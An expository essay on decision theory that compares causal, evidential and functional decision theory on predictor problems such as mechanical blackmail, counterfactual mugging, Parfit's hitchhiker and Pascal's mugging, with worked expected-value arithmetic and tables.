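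Gallow admits that such behaviour leads to poverty in the long run. He calls it an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons", in which a series of rational choices ruins someone who can't bind himself. This may excuse the $60, but the original Adversarial Offer involves only one choice, so the buyer can't blame a conflict with his past or future self.

Causal decision theorists have another way to defend a single choice. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow says people confuse control over their own beliefs with control over the world. Schwarz defends two-boxing by asking what a friend who could see inside the boxes would advise, and Gallow's remedy is similar.

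The friend is less help in the Adversarial Offer. She would always want the buyer to take a box with $3 in it, so she would never advise him to decline. But which box she recommended would depend on contents the buyer can't see. If he chose for himself, he would pick an empty box three times out of four.

Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts that lets them ignore evidence an observer would use. This describes the buyer well, since he uses the seller's record to assess his purchase on Monday, and again on Tuesday once he has paid, but ignores it while choosing.

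Defenders of CDT can reply that the buyer cannot change the contents at any of these times, and that foreseeing regret is no reason to choose differently. Joyce holds that a person may rationally choose something he knows he will regret. Arntzenius (2007) argues in *No Regrets* that a rational person should never be able to foresee regretting a decision, and that standard CDT meets this requirement while EDT doesn't. The buyer seems to be a counterexample to the claim about CDT, since he knows before he pays that he will regret buying that box.

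Oesterheld and Conitzer also point out that Dutch books are among the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility, so it would be odd for a causal decision theorist to accept those arguments but reject this one. EDT is open to the same kind of attack, however. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017), Conitzer constructed a Dutch book against a woman who follows EDT and wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, without remembering any earlier waking. The bookmaker knows no more than she does, and she loses even though she understands the whole scheme. Conitzer takes this as a sign that she is irrational.

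In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes another series of choices in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT, and says that for almost any two theories, some cases favour one and some favour the other. Losing money to a predictor therefore can't on its own settle the dispute between EDT and CDT.

Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose the output of its decision procedure that gives the best results wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An agent that follows FDT seems to avoid both making the termite payment and buying a box. But Neal notes that the case for FDT is clearest when the predictor models the agent's own reasoning. FDT less clearly tells the buyer to decline if the seller relies only on statistics about other customers.

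## Deciding in advance how to answer threats

The homeowner who pays after reading the termite letter and the buyer who takes an empty box both choose the act that looks best to them at the time. Each would have done better by choosing a policy before the predictor made her forecast and sticking to it. A policy is a rule, set in advance, for what to do in each situation that may arise. An agent can compare policies by their average results over all these situations, including ones she never ends up in.

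Refusing is the better policy for the homeowner, even though paying looks better once she has the letter. Under functional decision theory (FDT), she should refuse even if she made no plan and has already opened the letter.

### How an FDT agent chooses

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the theory with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and someone enters 6,288 + 1,048 on each, both show 7,336, although neither affects the other. Anyone who imagines the first calculator showing a different answer should imagine the second showing that answer too. But if both calculators happen to be pink, imagining that one is green is no reason to imagine that the other is green.

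They call the first kind of connection subjunctive dependence. The two answers depend on the same mathematical function because both machines compute it. An agent's decision procedure is also a function, which takes her beliefs and observations and returns an act. A good predictor has worked out what this function returns, so the forecast depends on the function just as her act does. Termites work out nothing about the homeowner, so their presence does not depend on the homeowner's decision procedure.

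An FDT agent chooses in four steps:

1. She builds a model of the world in which one variable stands for the output of her decision procedure, given what she has observed. The model links this variable to everything that depends on it, including her own act and any forecast of that act.
2. For each act open to her, she imagines that the procedure returns it. She recalculates everything that depends on the variable and leaves the rest unchanged.
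3. She works out the expected utility of each imagined world.
4. She does the act whose imagined world has the highest expected utility.

If x is what she has observed, the formula is:

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(FDT(x) = A)) · U(o)

A CDT agent imagines changing her act, while an FDT agent imagines changing the output of the procedure that produces the act. CDT and EDT agents begin by ruling out every world in which they would not have seen what they have just seen. An FDT agent uses what she has seen only to identify which output she is choosing, so she can imagine that she would have seen something else if her procedure returned a different act.

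In the termite case, the agent imagines that a different choice would change whether the letter comes but not whether she has termites, so she refuses to pay. In Newcomb's problem, she imagines the prediction changing along with her choice, so she takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

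The second step is the least developed part of the theory. If the agent's procedure returns "refuse", then supposing that it returns "pay" is like supposing that 6,288 + 1,048 is 7,337. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that nobody has a good account of such suppositions. In mathematics, everything follows from a contradiction, so the supposition would imply both that Newcomb's box is full and that it is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method, but point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who pays, which is at least possible. The blackmail calculations below need only this more modest supposition.

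### A blackmailer who makes forecasts

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She doesn't want to harm herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

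CDT and EDT agents pay, since the program is already running and $1,000 is much less than $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows it is safe to threaten them. An FDT agent reasons that if her decision procedure returned "refuse", the blackmailer would almost certainly have left her alone, so she refuses.

Her answer depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. If the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average, compared with $1,000 for paying. Once the error rate passes 0.1%, an FDT agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, apparently a slip for 0.11%.)

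An invented case with smaller numbers shows the trade-off more clearly. Exposure would cost the victim 100, and the blackmailer demands 20. He threatens only people he predicts will pay, and he always carries out a threat if the victim refuses. His forecasts are right with probability a, for payers and refusers alike:

Average loss for payers = 20a

Average loss for refusers = 100(1 − a)

| Accuracy | Payers lose | Refusers lose |
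|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 20 |
| 5/6, or about 83.3% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 90% | 18 | 10 |
| 99% | 19.8 | 1 |

Refusing is the better policy when the accuracy is above 5/6. Once the threat has arrived, a CDT agent pays at any accuracy, because paying loses 20 and refusing loses 100.

A victim who follows FDT will pay a small enough demand. If the blackmailer predicts her policy with 90% accuracy, refusing loses her 10 on average and paying a demand of D loses her 0.9 × D, so she pays any demand below about 11. A blackmailer who knows this can ask for 11 and get it. If his accuracy rises to 99%, the most he can get is about 1, because he is less likely to threaten her by mistake if she is a refuser.

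### Binding oneself beforehand

A CDT agent can also see the advantage of refusing if she thinks about it early enough. Before the blackmailer makes his forecast, she could sign a contract to forfeit 200 if she ever pays a blackmailer. Signing would cause him to expect a refusal. If his forecasts are 90% accurate, this would reduce her average loss from 18 to 10, so the contract is worth up to 8 to her. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that CDT and EDT agents would both pay for a chance to bind themselves this way.

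The agent has to sign the contract before the forecast. If she first hears of the blackmailer when his threat arrives, CDT gives her no reason to sign, because the contract would then make her lose 100 instead of 20. An FDT agent needs neither advance warning nor a contract, because she acts as the contract would have required.

Yudkowsky and Soares object to CDT because, before the next forecast, its followers would want to stop following it. Some causal decision theorists accept that they would want to stop, and say it can be rational to make oneself choose irrationally later. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the issue to matter especially for computer programs, which are easier to copy and often easier to predict than people.

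One advantage of a contract over FDT is that a blackmailer can read it. Someone who only says she follows FDT sounds just like a CDT agent who says so in the hope that he will leave her alone. If he can't tell them apart, his accuracy may fall below 5/6, and then FDT itself recommends paying.

Schwarz proposes that an agent could also get the benefits of refusing by changing what she cares about. Suppose giving in would hurt the victim's pride by the equivalent of 81. Paying then costs her 101 in total and refusing costs 100, so even under CDT she refuses after the threat arrives. Schwarz notes that blackmailers rarely threaten vengeful CDT agents either. But pride doesn't adjust to how well the blackmailer predicts. If his predictions are 80% accurate, a proud victim still refuses and loses more money on average than a payer, whereas an FDT agent who cares only about money pays.

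### Refusing after the threat arrives

If a blackmailer predicts with 90% accuracy whether people will refuse, 900 of 1,000 refusers never hear from him. The other 100 are threatened, refuse and lose 100 each, which is 80 more than they would lose by paying. Schwarz thinks it would be insane for them to refuse. FDT advises refusing because someone who refuses would probably not have been threatened, but he considers this irrelevant: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He also stipulates that the victim will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter other blackmailers.

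In his own example, refusal looks absurd because the victim can avoid ruin by paying just $1, but an FDT agent would usually pay so little. If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, she refuses to pay $1 only if the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer in fewer than about one in a million cases. The objection is stronger when the demand is $1,000, because she then refuses at any error rate below about 1 in 1,000.

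Defenders of FDT can reply that refusers cannot both avoid most threats and give in to the rest. Only people the blackmailer has misjudged have the chance to save 80 by giving in. If all 1,000 would give in when threatened, they are payers, so he would threaten 900 of them, and together they would lose 18,000 instead of 10,000.

Schwarz accepts that people who follow FDT often do better on average across a population, but he doubts that this is the right test. He would rather compare how well people do by following each theory in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems arose. By that standard, a victim who follows CDT ends up 80 better off each time she faces a threat. He admits that he can't prove his test is right, and that neither side can establish its verdict from neutral premises.

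One defender of FDT, quoted in the discussion of Schwarz's post, argues that the person reading the threat may exist only in the blackmailer's forecast. If so, her refusal prevents the real threat. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real. His confidence seems reasonable unless the blackmailer forecasts by simulating people in detail, which an ordinary blackmailer cannot do.

*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* modifies a more extreme case from the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must choose between two boxes. Right is empty and costs $100, while Left is free but may contain a bomb. A predictor put a bomb in Left if he expected the agent to choose Right either on learning that there was a bomb or on learning that there wasn't. The agent learns that Left contains a bomb. If the predictor is accurate enough, an FDT agent takes Left and burns to death, because a policy of always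 taking Left saves $100 and almost never leads to a bomb.

The essay defends this verdict by saying that she was extraordinarily unlucky, like someone who accepts a favourable bet and loses. The comparison is imperfect, because she can still pay $100 and live, whereas a gambler can't change anything once the coin has landed. But the essay also shows that CDT has a similar problem. It adapts Spencer's Two Rooms so that an agent who enters the first room burns to death, while one who enters the second can take a cookie or choose between two boxes. One box leads to a year of torment followed by death, and the other to a very long and happy life. As in Spencer's version, a CDT agent avoids the second room because she foresees picking the wrong box, so she burns when she could have had a cookie. She does this every time, while an FDT agent facing MacAskill's boxes hardly ever burns.

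Schwarz has another objection that these replies do not answer. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so as an FDT agent he has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and happy. A CDT agent whose father also followed CDT would probably not exist, but that does not answer the objection, because the son already exists and his own policy cannot change what his father did. The example shows that FDT requires the agent to consider everyone who uses the same procedure, which goes further than choosing a good policy for oneself.

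### Telling a threat from an offer

An FDT agent refuses the blackmailer but pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. The agent is dying in a desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 once they get there. The driver cannot enforce the deal but detects lies with 99% accuracy. An agent who follows CDT or EDT would keep her money once she was safe, and the driver can foresee this and leaves her behind. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, agents who would pay lose about $11,000 on average, compared with $990,000 for those who would not.

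An offer promises a benefit if the agent complies, and a threat promises a harm if she does not. Wording alone doesn't distinguish them, since a driver selling a ride out of the desert could say "pay me or die in the desert" and a blackmailer could offer to sell his silence. A more useful test is what each would have done if he had expected her to refuse. The driver would have left her to die, while the blackmailer would have left her alone. A reputation for refusing therefore harms her with the driver but protects her from the blackmailer.

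This test also deals with manipulators who disguise threats as rescues. Once Bentham's mugger has made his arrangement with the thug, paying does save the finger. But the mugger would not have hired the thug if he had expected Bentham to refuse, so a known policy of refusing would have protected both the money and the finger. A man drowning in a pond would be there whatever Bentham's policy was. Bentham can therefore refuse the mugger and still rescue the swimmer, whereas his earlier theories could not justify doing both. However, the test depends on the manipulator's motives, which a victim may not know. For example, a shopkeeper who pays a man to "protect" her windows may be unsure whether he would break them himself.

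The philosopher David Gauthier held a view between CDT and FDT. As *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* describes it, an agent may abandon a commitment if keeping it would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. On this view, the hitchhiker should pay, because she would have died without the commitment. In the invented blackmail case, the agent should give in once a threat arrives, because she would lose 100 by refusing and would have lost only 20 without the commitment. The view allows her to accept offers that require trust, but a blackmailer who knows she holds it has no reason to leave her alone.

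### When both sides commit

A policy of refusing works only if the blackmailer takes it into account. He could commit himself to threatening everyone, whatever he expects them to do. Suppose carrying out a threat costs him 10, perhaps because it exposes him as a blackmailer, and his forecasts are perfect. The results, with the victim's first, are:

| | Victim always refuses | Victim pays if threatened |
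|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer threatens everyone | −100, −10 | −20, +20 |
| Blackmailer threatens only payers | 0, 0 | −20, +20 |

A victim does better by paying if she knows that the blackmailer has already committed to threatening everyone, and a blackmailer does better by leaving the victim alone if he knows that she has already committed to refusing. Each therefore wants to commit first and make sure the other knows it. If both commit before learning what the other has done, the blackmailer carries out the threat and both get their worst result.

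FDT doesn't settle which side gets to commit first. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a blackmailer who responds to a forecast of what the victim will do, so the victim's policy influences his. An FDT agent has no such influence over a blackmailer who ignores forecasts, so she pays him. But if she is known to pay anyone who has visibly committed himself, blackmailers have a reason to make such commitments. She could refuse them as well, reasoning that they would not have committed themselves if they had expected her to refuse.

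The right policy then depends on how many blackmailers make threats whatever her policy is. Suppose a fraction f of them threaten everyone, the rest forecast her response perfectly, and she can't tell the two kinds apart. Paying costs her 20 for each blackmailer she meets, and refusing costs 100 × f on average. She should refuse if fewer than one in five threaten everyone.

### Paying after losing a coin toss

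If an agent whose policy is to refuse threats receives one anyway, the blackmailer has made a mistake. *Counterfactual Mugging*, an online post, describes a case in which the best policy requires giving up money even though the predictor has made no mistake. A perfectly reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid after tails. She learns of the game after the coin has landed tails, and she will never meet Omega again.

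Judged as a policy, paying is worth:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

A policy of refusing earns nothing, so someone who follows the best policy hands over $100. If Omega predicts correctly with probability a, payers get $5,000 × a − $50 on average and refusers get $5,000 × (1 − a), so paying is better if Omega's accuracy is above 50.5%, only slightly better than chance. CDT and EDT agents refuse because they know that the coin has landed tails and that paying will bring them nothing.

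The agent could have committed herself in advance if she had known about the game before the toss, but in the post's scenario she never knew the rules without also knowing the result. She has to imagine knowing the rules but not the result and choose as she would have chosen then, and it is not obvious which of the things she now knows she should pretend not to know.

A commenter in an online discussion of *counterfactual mugging* sharpens this difficulty with a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. Suppose a box contains No-mega with probability p and otherwise Omega, who plays the original game. Before the box opens, the expected value of a policy of paying is (1 − p) × $4,950, and that of refusing is p × $10,000. Refusing is better if p is above about 33%.

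Once Omega has come out of the box and asked for $100, the agent still has to decide whether to count the rewards that No-mega would have given her. She should count them if she evaluates her policy from before the box opened, but not if she evaluates it from just before the coin toss. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that someone can always design one problem to punish an agent for sensible behaviour in another. But a person who chooses policies still has to judge which predictors she might have met, and she may have very little evidence about that.

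### Refusing Pascal's mugger

The stranger in Yudkowsky's 2007 post makes a threat, so a policy of refusing might deter him. One commenter argued that taking such threats seriously would let anyone "yank my chain" by naming a big enough number, and that other people would soon find this out. A policy of refusing does discourage liars, but that saves only the ordinary sums they could take. To outweigh the stranger's threat, the policy must also affect the behavior of people who really would kill.

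It could do so. Suppose, for illustration, that every genuine killer would threaten a known payer, and would kill the victims 2% of the time even after receiving the money. Only 1% would threaten a known refuser, but they would always carry out the threat. If c is the credence that such a killer exists and N is the number of victims, then:

Expected deaths under a policy of paying = c × 0.02 × N

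Expected deaths under a policy of refusing = c × 0.01 × N

Refusing halves the expected deaths, whatever c and N are. The stranger can't reverse this by naming a larger N, because N multiplies the expected deaths from both refusing and paying.

However, the result depends on the 2%. If genuine killers always spare the victims after payment, paying costs only money, while refusing still risks c × 0.01 × N deaths. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, that outweighs any sum of money unless c is almost unimaginably small. Even if the killer forecast far better than in this example, refusing would not be the better policy unless the forecasts were almost infallible. The policy view therefore gives the listener a possible reason to refuse, but she has to compare two tiny risks she knows almost nothing about.

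Bostrom's mugger makes an offer, so deterrence is no help. If he really is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, a reputation for refusing costs Pascal the reward, just as it costs the hitchhiker her ride. Pascal's only policy reason to refuse is that paying would attract impostors. Let p be the chance that he meets a genuine Operator at some point in his life and still has something to pay with. If N is the number of happy days the Operator promises and L is what Pascal loses to impostors, then:

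Value of a policy of paying = p × N − L

L cannot be larger than everything Pascal has, which is about 10,000 happy days. If p is 10⁻¹⁶, a promise of 10²⁰ days has an expected value of 10,000 days, and a promise of 10²¹ days is worth ten times that. For any fixed p above zero, some promise is large enough to make losing everything to impostors worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Soares don't apply FDT to Pascal's mugging, so this conclusion is an inference from the arithmetic. It agrees with the reply to Mowshowitz's policy of refusing muggers, which is that the losses are all of ordinary size.

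Commenters had a similar argument in an online discussion called *Does this solve Pascal's Muggings?*. One said that handing over a wallet has many hidden downsides, including damage to one's reputation and having no money left if a genuine mugger comes along later. Another replied that these downsides hardly depend on the size of the promise, so the mugger can always promise enough to outweigh them. The first answered that some of them do grow with the promise, because if such vast rewards are possible at all, the money might buy a better one elsewhere.

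This answer identifies a real exception, since the value of saving the wallet for a later mugger has no obvious limit. But Pascal still couldn't spend his money normally, because he would have to keep it for whichever stranger eventually made the most attractive promise.

FDT changes which probabilities an agent uses, but she still multiplies them by utilities and adds up the results. A low enough ceiling on utility would let Pascal keep his wallet whether he followed FDT, CDT or EDT.
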